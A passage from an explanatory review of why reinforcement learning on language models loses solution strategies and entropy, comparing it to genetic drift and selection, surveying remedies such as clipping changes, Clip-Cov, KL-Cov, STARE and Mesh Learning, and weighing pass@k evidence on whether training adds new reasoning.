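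How much the more common correct strategy gains depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, if all the wrong answers belong to a single strategy, the 60:40 split among correct answers becomes about 83:17 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. If the wrong answers are spread thinly over a very large number of strategies, the split becomes about 99:1, because the correct strategies' logits have to rise much further to displace them, which gives the more common correct strategy more time to increase its lead.

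The ordinary gradient is closer to what developers use, so neutrality is probably the optimistic case for GRPO. But the amplification slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because the advantages of correct answers shrink towards zero. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem almost every time while keeping a usable minority strategy.

### Loss by chance

Even neutral strategies can disappear. In the Wright–Fisher model of repeated random sampling, one variant in a finite population eventually replaces all the others when there is no selection or mutation. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) used this model in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* to explain why language models lose variety when developers train them repeatedly on their own text.

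Consider the case of two equally correct strategies, algebra at 60% and trial and error at 40%. Each round samples eight answers at random, and their frequencies become the new shares. Algebra might move to 5/8 or 3/8, but on average its share does not change. Once a strategy reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there. If algebra ends at 100% with probability x and at 0% otherwise, its average final share is x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x. That average must still be 60%, so under pure drift each strategy's chance of taking over equals its starting share, 0.6 for algebra and 0.4 for trial and error.

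The process can be quick. The chance that two random answers use different strategies starts at 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 and is multiplied by 7/8 each round, on average, so it is about 0.03 after 20 rounds. Gilestro (2026) confirmed this rate of decay in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, using simulations of models that learn only from their predecessor's output.

Reinforcement learning replaces much less of the policy at each step. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model the change in each share as the expected change plus η times the sampling error. If η is 0.1, the variance of the random change is 1/100 of what it is under full replacement, and the 20 rounds become about 2,000 steps. In the limit of small steps, the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the variance for the same amount of learning.

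They illustrated this with a toy simulation that involved no language model. It had 12 possible outputs, eight of them correct and divided among three strategies. With STaR, one output dominated almost at once. With GRPO and a batch of 16, the median run took about 4,700 steps to reach fixation, which they defined as one output holding at least 75% of the probability and one strategy at least 90%. With a batch of 64, no run reached fixation within 5,000 steps.

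Rad and colleagues independently compare finite sampling to genetic drift. Averaging over G rollouts leaves random fluctuations whose typical size is proportional to 1/√G and whose covariance has the Wright–Fisher form. The fluctuations are largest for strategies with intermediate shares and vanish near 0% and 100%. They would remain even if the checker never made a mistake.

Both models probably overstate drift late in training. A Wright–Fisher population keeps drifting when all its members are equally fit, but a group whose answers are all correct gives GRPO no learning signal. If k of G rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). The chance division of the k correct answers between two strategies therefore adds noise to the gap between their logits, with variance proportional to (G − k)/G, the share of wrong answers. In groups of eight, this variance is one-seventh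 as large with one wrong answer as with seven, so drift among correct strategies fades as the model masters a problem. Rad and colleagues mention that the advantages rescale the noise, but they treat the factor as ordinary in size.

Drift is also a poor explanation for the early fall in entropy. That fall is steep and similar across runs, which fits the covariance between confidence and correctness much better than accumulated chance. Drift could still determine which of several working methods survives, and repeated runs from the same base model would help show whether it does. Under pure drift, a strategy that starts with a 40% share should take over in about 40% of the runs. Under the amplification that Rad and colleagues derive, a strategy with a 60% share should nearly always displace it.

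### The strategy-collapse theorem

These models take the list of strategies as given. Huang and colleagues derive it from the network, using the coupling between rollouts. Two rollouts count as neighbours if their coupling is positive and their couplings with every other rollout in the sample are nearly the same (within 5% of the largest coupling, in the experiments). Rollout 1 can be a neighbour of 2, and 2 of 3, without 1 being a neighbour of 3, so Huang and colleagues put two rollouts in the same strategy only if the two have exactly the same set of neighbours. The definition doesn't use the content of the rollouts, but the resulting groups largely matched recognisable solution methods.

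Their main theorem concerns GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. With high probability, after a short initial period, a single strategy has nearly all of the probability for a given prompt, which could mean 99% at a typical learning rate. The initial period takes far fewer steps than an answer has tokens, and the result holds until the number of steps reaches 1/η.

The theorem has several conditions:

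- Accuracy on the test problems stays strictly between 0 and 1 throughout.
- The training and test problems are large samples from the same distribution.
- The software refreshes the policy that generates rollouts at every step.
- The learning rate is much smaller than the clipping limit, and 1/η is much larger than the answer length in tokens but much smaller than its cube.

With a learning rate η of one in a million and answers of 1,000 tokens, 1/η is a million, which lies between the answer length and its cube, a billion. With answers of 100 tokens, the cube of the length is only a million, equal to 1/η, so the last condition fails. The theorem therefore applies to long reasoning with small updates, which Huang and colleagues consider standard practice.

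The theorem assumes a grouping into strategies that is fixed before training starts, so it describes competition among those strategies and does not address whether training forms new ones. Its conclusion is closer to the winner-takes-all result of Rad and colleagues than to neutrality.

Huang and colleagues use a second theorem to explain the late drop in accuracy in their runs. They prove that the number of usable strategies across N test problems must be at least of the order of

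m × N^(accuracy − γ)

where m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem starts with, and γ is a limit on how often a rollout for one problem gives the answer to another. High accuracy therefore requires many strategies. If training goes well, the first theorem implies that strategies disappear, and eventually too few remain to support the accuracy. Something has to give, and they argue that it is the accuracy.

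This second step is less convincing than the first. A model with one reliable method for each problem would score 100%, so concentrating on a single strategy does not obviously make a model fail. The bound also holds only up to a constant factor, so it cannot show the point at which accuracy must fall. Huang and colleagues checked it on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters and set m to 4, the smallest number of methods that another language model listed for any of 1,000 maths problems. All the models satisfied the bound, but many models would also satisfy it under a rival theory.

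They also acknowledge that the argument does not apply to GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because so few answers are possible that γ is close to 1. They expect an occasional run to avoid collapse, since the first theorem holds only with high probability.

Tracking strategies during training is expensive, so they propose a warning sign, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. Let v_i be the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the logits. The index is

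|Σ v_i|² / Σ |v_i|²

The index equals 1 when the gradients in a group are unrelated and equals the number of rollouts when they are identical. Huang and colleagues measured it in two models before reinforcement learning and set a warning threshold of 1.013, three standard deviations above the baseline. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early in training, well before it surged and accuracy dropped.

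The threshold is very low. Each group had 16 rollouts, and for 16 gradients of equal length, an index of 1.013 means an average cosine similarity of 0.0009. The alarm therefore detects the first signs that rollouts are pulling the model in the same direction, but it is of little use for predicting when accuracy will start to fall.

### How far the biological comparison holds

Gilestro, whose subject is successive generations of models rather than steps within one training run, labels each biological parallel as derived, measured or hypothetical. Sorting the parallels for reinforcement learning in a similar way gives this:

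| Biology | Reinforcement learning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Probability moves towards strategies with above-average reward | Derived for idealised updates; ordinary gradient also favours common strategies |
| Drift | Luck in which rollouts the policy samples | Derived for independent strategies; strength in language models unknown |
| Population size | Batch size relative to learning rate | Derived in the same idealised model |
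| Fixation | One strategy holds nearly all the probability | Approximate, since no share reaches exactly 100% |
| Mutation | New combinations of steps, and side effects of updates | Suggestive only |
| Changed environment | A new task or reward | Suggestive, apart from constructed cases such as Alice and Bob |

The replicator equation refers only to shares, and a policy assigns shares to strategies, so the equation can apply to a language model even though the model is one network with no individuals that live or die. For drift, the sampled outputs serve as the population, as they do in Gilestro's model. A Wright–Fisher variant that leaves no copies in one generation is gone, but a strategy that no rollout used in one training step keeps nearly all of its probability. Training therefore resembles a population in which only a few individuals die each season, and such a population loses its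 variants slowly.

Another objection is that mutations occur whether or not they are useful, while gradient updates move the model towards higher reward. But an update gets its direction from comparing the rewards of sampled rollouts, so it corresponds to selection, which has a direction in biology too. The objection is stronger when an update that reinforces one strategy also raises the probability of a related one that no rollout has used. The nearest biological parallel is selection on one trait that changes another because the same genes affect both. Even so, the claim that training creates no new strategies is weakest here, because gradient updates could build up an unsampled strategy over many steps in a way that has no close match in the replicator equation.

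Another problem for this view is that softmax probabilities never reach zero. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that, in their equations, a share that starts at zero stays there and a positive share never reaches zero in a finite time. Only the second result strictly applies to a language model. Whether a strategy is lost in practice depends on the length of the run, and the loss is reversible in principle, whereas a population that has lost an allele can regain it only through mutation or immigration.

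Barzdukas and colleagues constructed an example of variation that outlasts a round of selection. They built a model from policies whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks improved its performance on those, but not on 2027 tasks. The first round had apparently left enough of the policies that the second round needed. Gilestro found a related effect in small text-generating networks trained on their own output. The networks kept assigning some probability to items missing from their training data, and so lost variety more slowly than drift predicts.

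Shared parameters are the most serious difficulty, because the derivations treat strategies as separate options that affect each other only by competing for probability. Yet the comparison requires some sharing. A strategy such as algebra consists of an enormous number of possible texts, each with a tiny probability. In a lookup table with one entry per text, rewarding one algebraic solution would barely affect the others. Algebra can become more or less likely as a unit only because its solutions share parameters. Sharing across problems may also weaken drift. If rewarding algebra on one problem reinforces it on hundreds of others, luck averages out over the thousands of rollouts in a batch instead of the eight or sixteen for a single prompt.

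But sharing also extends across strategies. Alice and Bob behaved like two separate variants because Barzdukas and colleagues had trained them to give different answers under different names. Algebra and trial-and-error share notation, arithmetic and many intermediate steps, so training on one also affects the other.

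## The view that better algorithms can keep strategies alive

On the fixed-stock view, learning uses up variety. Other researchers attribute the loss to particular objectives, and sometimes to particular software, and expect better algorithms to prevent it. Jin and colleagues support this position with their finding that accuracy can rise while entropy stays near its starting value. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that an update's effect on entropy depends on which rollouts go into it, so developers can choose rollouts that improve the model without reducing its variety.

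The proposed remedies act on the objective, the clipping rule, individual tokens, whole rollouts or whole strategies. Most slow the loss of strategies, but very few can bring back one that the policy has stopped sampling.

### Bonuses and penalties

The traditional remedy adds a bonus to the objective, equal to the policy entropy times a coefficient. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but the model scored no better than with other methods. They also tried a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's. This also stabilised entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

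A surge in entropy is of little use. When Xu and colleagues used an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, entropy surged after about 400 steps, and answers grew longer and less controlled. Average accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. But pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, was only 50.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 59.8% for GRPO. A likely reason is that the bonus raises the logit of every token that is rarer than average at its position, whether the token starts another line of proof or is nonsense.

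Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can't reliably protect strategies either. Suppose that training maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best policy then gives strategy a a share proportional to

q_a e^(R_a/β)

where q_a is its share in the base model and R_a its reward. Say that the base model splits 60:40 between algebra and trial and error, which are right 90% and 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the split becomes 80:20. With β = 0.01, algebra is about 33,000 times as common as trial and error. The theorem generalises this to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Whatever share short of 100% one names, the best strategy will exceed it once the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β.

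The theorem doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards. In the KL formula, two equally good methods keep their original 60:40 split at any β, so a fixed penalty can protect alternatives that work equally well. It doesn't protect a method that is worse now but would be better under a different task or reward, and this case matters most for standing variation. Huang and colleagues use effective rewards derived from the training dynamics, so methods with the same accuracy might still have different effective rewards.

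An adjustable coefficient avoids some of these problems. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that switches on only when entropy is below a target. Its coefficient rises by a fixed amount at each step below the target and falls by the same amount at each step above it.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, put a similar controller into the advantage itself. One version of their method, REPO, replaces the advantage A of a token with

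A − ζ|A|(log p + H)

where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy at its position. With ζ = 0.05 and H = 0.3, a token with a probability of 0.01 has its advantage changed from +1 to +1.22 in a correct rollout, and from −1 to −0.78 in a wrong one. For a token with a probability of 0.95 the advantage barely changes. The controller doubles ζ when entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above. Petrenko and colleagues prove that another version of REPO is equivalent to an ordinary entropy bonus, estimated from sampled tokens to save memory. The failure of fixed bonuses is thus partly a failure of control.

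### The two clipping thresholds

The clipping rule uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the rollout. A token in a correct rollout stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, and a token in a wrong rollout stops once it falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε_high and ε_low are usually 0.2.

The upper limit affects rare tokens most. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore holds back the rare tokens that would raise entropy if they became more likely. Clip-higher, introduced with *DAPO*, raises ε_high to 0.28, so the rare token can reach 0.0128.

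In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of clipping by giving rollouts random rewards, so there was nothing to learn and likely answers were rewarded no more than unlikely ones. Entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. When they removed only the upper limit, entropy rose. This is the best evidence that part of the collapse comes from the algorithm and not from learning.

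They also prove that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it if one token has nearly all the probability at a position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token needs a probability of about 98.7%. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions in that model, but only ones that already have little entropy.

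A direct test by Park and colleagues fills much of this gap. They copied a model and its optimizer state after one update, then applied the same second update with neither limit, with each limit alone, and with both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. With equal thresholds, the two limits together lowered entropy.

Jin and colleagues varied the thresholds in full training runs, and the effects went in the same directions. Raising ε_high to 0.28 prevented collapse and increased entropy. Raising ε_low to 0.28 made the collapse worse, and lowering ε_low to 0.12 made the collapse milder.

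Removing the upper limit also seems to preserve useful variety. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Park and colleagues, average pass@32 on four maths benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy stayed at about 38%. When they removed the lower limit instead, pass@32 fell to 50.2%.

Clipping only partly explains the fall in entropy, however. With real rewards, entropy still fell after Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, though less than before. Entropy also collapses when each batch gets a single update, and Clip-higher has no effect in that case because every ratio equals 1.

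Petrenko and colleagues found a more mundane cause of entropy loss, which is rounding error. Training software often rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.03 apart, so rounding can change a ratio by about 3%. They prove that these errors push ratios upwards on average. This lowers entropy in two ways, because tokens in correct rollouts hit the upper limit too early and tokens in wrong rollouts hit the lower limit too late.

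They removed the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format. The entropy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO method then rose instead of collapsing on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps. They conclude that some collapses in earlier reports may have been numerical artefacts. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, and other groups have seldom checked for the problem.

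### Restraining and reweighting tokens

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which both select tokens by their covariance scores. Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov selects the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the batch for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It then penalises changes to those tokens' probabilities, measured from their values when the policy generated the rollouts.

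Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov outperforms GRPO by 2.0 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger. After GRPO's entropy levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because pretraining had given it more potential for exploration to uncover, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

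Clip-Cov has also worked for an agent. *What Broke & Why* describes a later version of its search agent in which entropy drifted down only from 0.73 to 0.64 nats with Clip-Cov. The first version, without entropy control, had started at just 0.188 nats, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of Clip-Cov.

*STARE* (by Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent) instead boosts rare tokens in correct rollouts. When entropy is below 0.3 nats, it multiplies the advantage of the least probable 10% of tokens in those rollouts by 1.1. Otherwise, it leaves GRPO unchanged. The boosted tokens often express doubt or correction, such as "but" and "instead".

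Such a small change is enough because the upward and downward pressures on entropy nearly cancel. Without the 0.3 threshold, Luo and colleagues found that a multiplier of 1.01 already slowed the collapse, 1.05 made entropy grow, and 2 made it diverge. In their 7-billion-parameter run, an improved version of GRPO peaked on AIME problems at around step 1,000, while STARE kept improving until step 5,000. STARE averaged 54.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for the improved GRPO.

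Xu and colleagues balance the two pressures exactly. They estimate each token's effect on entropy and add up the increases (I) and the decreases (D) in a batch. Their method, OPEFO, then multiplies updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and updates that lower it by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

If D is 3 and I is 2, then λ is 0.2 and both totals become 2.4. Over a whole run, λ averaged only 0.001, which fits the near-cancellation in STARE. OPEFO averaged 52.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO.

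Their results are also the best argument against the whole family of algorithms. GRPO with one update per batch instead of eight averaged 50.1%, although its entropy collapsed. With eight updates, Clip-Cov averaged 50.7%, KL-Cov 50.5% and Clip-higher 49.8%. In a second model, the average benchmark scores for Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and single-update GRPO were within 0.2 points of one another. Single-update GRPO also had a higher pass@32 on the 2024 AIME (61.3%) than Clip-Cov (59.0%) or KL-Cov (60.1%). Much of the apparent benefit of preserving entropy may therefore come from offsetting the harm from reusing rollouts, which developers can avoid more directly by making one update per batch.

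Petrenko and colleagues' best result supports the same conclusion. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with one update per batch and the more precise number format solved 79% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 71% of its harder ones without explicit entropy control. However, single-update training makes it harder to generate rollouts and update the model in parallel, so developers have a practical reason to want the other remedies.

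### Choosing the whole curve

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, controls entropy by discarding rollouts. When entropy falls below a chosen range, it discards the rollouts with positive advantages and trains only on the rest. When entropy rises above the range, it discards the ones with negative advantages. This changes entropy within a few steps, so a developer can schedule entropy the way they schedule the learning rate.

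They compared a fixed entropy target of 0.5 nats with targets that fell from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 during training. The fixed target became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then most answers were correct, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on a few wrong ones. A straight-line decline worked best, raising a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three maths benchmarks to 53.5%, from 47.2% with GRPO alone. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, the gain was smaller, from 47.4% to 49.8%.

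The best curve thus ends at low entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that the entropy a model maintains over the whole run predicts its accuracy better than its final entropy does. Runs that differed in entropy only near the end performed nearly the same. These results support using up variety slowly more than they support preserving it. They are compatible with the fixed-stock view, as long as the rate of depletion affects how much a model learns before the stock runs low.

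### Preserving strategies instead of entropy

All these methods measure variety in tokens, so they also count rewording as variety. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping outputs by meaning and calculating entropy from each group's share. If six of eight rollouts use algebra and two use trial and error, grouping them by method gives 0.56 nats, however varied the wording is. If all eight use algebra, it gives zero. Semantic entropy depends heavily on how outputs are grouped, since grouping by final answer alone would put algebra and trial and error together whenever both are right. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combines semantic and token entropy in one training method.

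Huang and colleagues' Mesh Learning works on strategies directly. Before training, a larger language model writes four short descriptions of different solution methods for each problem, without calculations or answers. During training, the policy produces a separate group of rollouts for each description and must check whether the suggested method fits before using it. At test time, the policy gets no descriptions and proposes a method itself.

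A second component stops any one method from outgrowing the others. For each method, the software averages the log-probability of its correct rollouts and subtracts the same average under the original model. The difference, g, measures how much the method has grown. The software turns the four values of g into shares with the softmax function and penalises any departure from 25% each. If the values are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the shares are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The penalty then pushes the first method down and the others up, the fourth most of all. If all four grow by the same amount, the penalty is zero, so it doesn't hinder improvement that the methods share.

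Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training settles at a point where every strategy keeps some probability. On the 2026 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best rival algorithm, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% and 10.0%. With four attempts at each of 30 problems, these gains amount to 16 and 4 more correct answers out of 120. The smaller model's gain over the best rival in pass@128 on the same problems was much larger, at 32.6 points. Mesh Learning also beat DAPO by about 4 points on a programming benchmark in both models.

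The descriptions alone added little. On the 2026 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO with descriptions but no balancing penalty scored the same as with plain GRPO, and adding descriptions to DAPO lowered the score by 6.7 points. Showing a model several methods evidently doesn't stop training from discarding most of them. The comparison suggests that strategies need protection during the updates.

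### Slowing a loss and restoring what is gone

In nature, variation can persist because selection favours rare types, because mutation creates new variants, or because immigrants bring them in. None of the work on algorithmic remedies shows that they are equivalent to these processes, so the comparisons below are inferences.

An entropy bonus is the closest match to selection for rarity. Applied to strategies in the replicator equation, with weight α, it gives

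dp_a/dt = p_a [(R_a − R̄) + α(−log p_a − H)]

where H is the entropy over strategies. The second term grows as a strategy becomes rarer, so equally good strategies move towards equal shares. It offers little protection to a strategy with a lower reward. If α is 0.005 and one strategy is 10 percentage points less accurate than another, it settles at e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, of the other's share.

A KL penalty for moving away from the base model resembles steady immigration from an ancestral population, but it is less protective. In simple population models, if immigrants replenish a type at a small rate m and the type has a selective disadvantage s, its share settles at about m/s, so doubling the disadvantage halves the share. Under a KL penalty, doubling the reward gap squares the factor by which the weaker strategy shrinks.

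Mutation has no clear counterpart among the remedies, since none of them deliberately creates a strategy.

| Remedy | Nearest biological counterpart | Could it restore a strategy the policy no longer samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Selection favouring rare types | In principle, but the push is tiny |
| Penalty for leaving the base model | Immigration from an ancestral population | Partly, if the base model used the strategy |
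| Clip-higher, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | Weaker selection | Not directly |
| STARE, OPEFO, REPO | Extra selection for rare types that appear | Not directly |
| Entrocraft | Selection that changes with the level of variation | Not directly |
| Mesh Learning's balancing penalty | Selection against the fastest-growing type | Not directly |
| Mesh Learning's descriptions | New conditions that expose hidden variation | Yes, if the model can still carry the method out |
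| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Replanting from stored seed | Yes, if the checkpoint still had it |

Most of these remedies only adjust the updates from sampled rollouts, so they can't help a strategy that is never sampled. The 5,000-step STARE run generated about 2.6 million rollouts. A strategy with a probability of one in 100 million on every prompt would appear an expected 0.03 times in that run, too rarely for any reweighting to help. An entropy bonus calculated over the whole vocabulary also affects unsampled tokens, but under ordinary policy gradient it again pushes rare ones less. At a position with 0.25 nats of entropy, a token with a probability of one in a million gets about 1/15,000 of the push on a token with a probability of 0.1.

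The descriptions in Mesh Learning can do more, because a policy that almost never chooses trial and error unprompted may still use it competently when a description suggests it. Trial and error would then be like the beach-mouse coat variant that might persist unseen among dark mice. Rollouts written partly by a teacher model would be closer to immigration, since they bring in the strategy itself.

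When the training software detects a collapse, *Long-MDR* restores variety by reloading the last checkpoint from before the collapse, along with the saved optimizer state. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This recovers whatever variety the checkpoint contained but loses the training done since.

In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, STARE also raised entropy again late in training, from around step 3,500, and accuracy rose with it. But entropy could have recovered because old methods returned, new ones appeared, or the wording became more varied.

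Some entropy can be lost before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a model trained for one pass over a set of worked examples had a token entropy of 0.078 nats early in reinforcement learning and 0.049 after 400 steps. A model trained for 5.8 passes had 0.018 and 0.004 at the same points. The paper concludes that collapse mainly makes correct solutions rarer in samples and does not shrink the set of problems the model could solve. If so, much of the lost variety is recoverable, though perhaps only with far more samples than a training run uses.

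Petrenko and colleagues came closest to testing how collapse harms a model when conditions change. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order, three times each. Models first trained with ordinary GRPO learned much less in the second stage than models first trained with DAPO or REPO. Unlike in the Alice and Bob experiment, the researchers planted no strategies. The result fits the comparison with a population that has used up its standing variation, but it also has a simpler explanation. A collapsed policy produces nearly identical rollouts on a new task, so GRPO has little to compare, whether or not any particular strategy has disappeared. Raising the collapsed model's entropy before the second stage would help distinguish between these explanations.

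### Too much entropy, and the reach of the evidence

Preserving entropy can also destroy a model's performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on a maths benchmark between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers ran into the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had no tokens to restrain. The model never recovered. Li and colleagues saw a smaller drop with Clip-Cov on the same benchmark, from 79.7% to 77.5%, as entropy rose sharply late in training.

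*Not All Entropy Is Equal* also compared several methods at two model sizes and found no stable ranking. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov at 7 billion. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on the benchmark where Clip-Cov failed. High entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy.

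Many of the reported gains are small compared with the noise. An AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points of pass@32. Park and colleagues repeated training with standard clipping three times, and pass@32 on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the runs. OPEFO beat single-update GRPO by 1.1 points on the same measure. Xu and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which tends to inflate the results of methods whose scores fluctuate.

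Most of the experiments use mathematics and open Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) went beyond Qwen and stabilised training in a Llama-based model and in InternLM3-8B, which repeatedly broke down under ordinary GRPO. STARE, AppWorld and the search agent extend the evidence to models that use tools. Apple and Tencent researchers wrote two of the main papers, but their experiments also used open models. None of these results comes from a production run of a large commercial model, where the training data, the rewards and the length of training could all change how much variety survives.

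## Whether trained models solve problems the base model could not

The fixed-stock view holds that training only makes existing solutions more common, so it predicts that the base model, given enough attempts, will solve every problem the trained model solves. If training can also build new solutions, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts.

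Ordinary accuracy can't separate these cases, because a problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts looks almost the same as one it never solves. The usual test is therefore pass@k with a large k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^k

For s = 1%, this is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256.

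On a single problem, the model with the higher success rate s has the higher pass@k at every k. The ranking of two models can change with k only when pass@k is averaged over several problems and each model is better on some of them. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has an average pass@1 of 10% and an average pass@64 of 99.9%. A trained model that solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second has averages of 45% and 50%. If a base model overtakes its trained version as k grows, training must have lowered s on some problems.

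### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but base models caught up and passed them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the quantitative problem set Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Some strongly trained models, including one trained with DAPO, began nearly 30 points ahead, but their base models still overtook them.

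A model can reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky answers are much less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the results there followed the same pattern.

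Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means that a text is easy for the model to predict. When the base model scored the trained model's answers, their perplexities matched the lower end of the range for the base model's own answers. This comparison used only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence about any rare problem that only the trained model can solve.

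The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points on held-out problems of the same type. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

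The test can detect when a model acquires new solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model across the whole range of k.

### The case for longer training

NVIDIA researchers argued in 2025 that runs like these stop too early. Their method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. An overlapping team later wrote in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) that ProRL shows long training "can expand the reasoning boundaries of LLMs".

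*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the recipe, describes training on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep entropy up, the team sampled rollouts at a high temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. They also raised the upper clipping limit and added a small KL penalty. Whenever progress stalled or scores fell, they replaced the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty stopped pulling the policy back towards the base model.

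In *Scaling Up RL*, single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The base model kept putting its answers in a box, the format used for maths problems, when the instructions asked for a pair of tags, and it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. The paper also notes that the trained model often made no meaningful progress on harder puzzle types because it lacked the necessary reasoning skills or background knowledge.

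NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* extends the claim to a second version, which was trained for more than 3,000 steps and improved on both pass@1 and pass@k. NVIDIA later wrote that the team had "hit a wall", with progress slowing and sometimes reversing after thousands of steps.

Liu and colleagues attribute the limit to too few rollouts. They show that, in a single simplified update, sampled tokens always help raise the total probability of correct answers, while unsampled tokens can raise or lower it. Using more rollouts reduces the unsampled portion. If a solution has a 1% chance of appearing in each rollout, 16 rollouts miss it about 85% of the time, and 512 rollouts miss it about 0.6% of the time.

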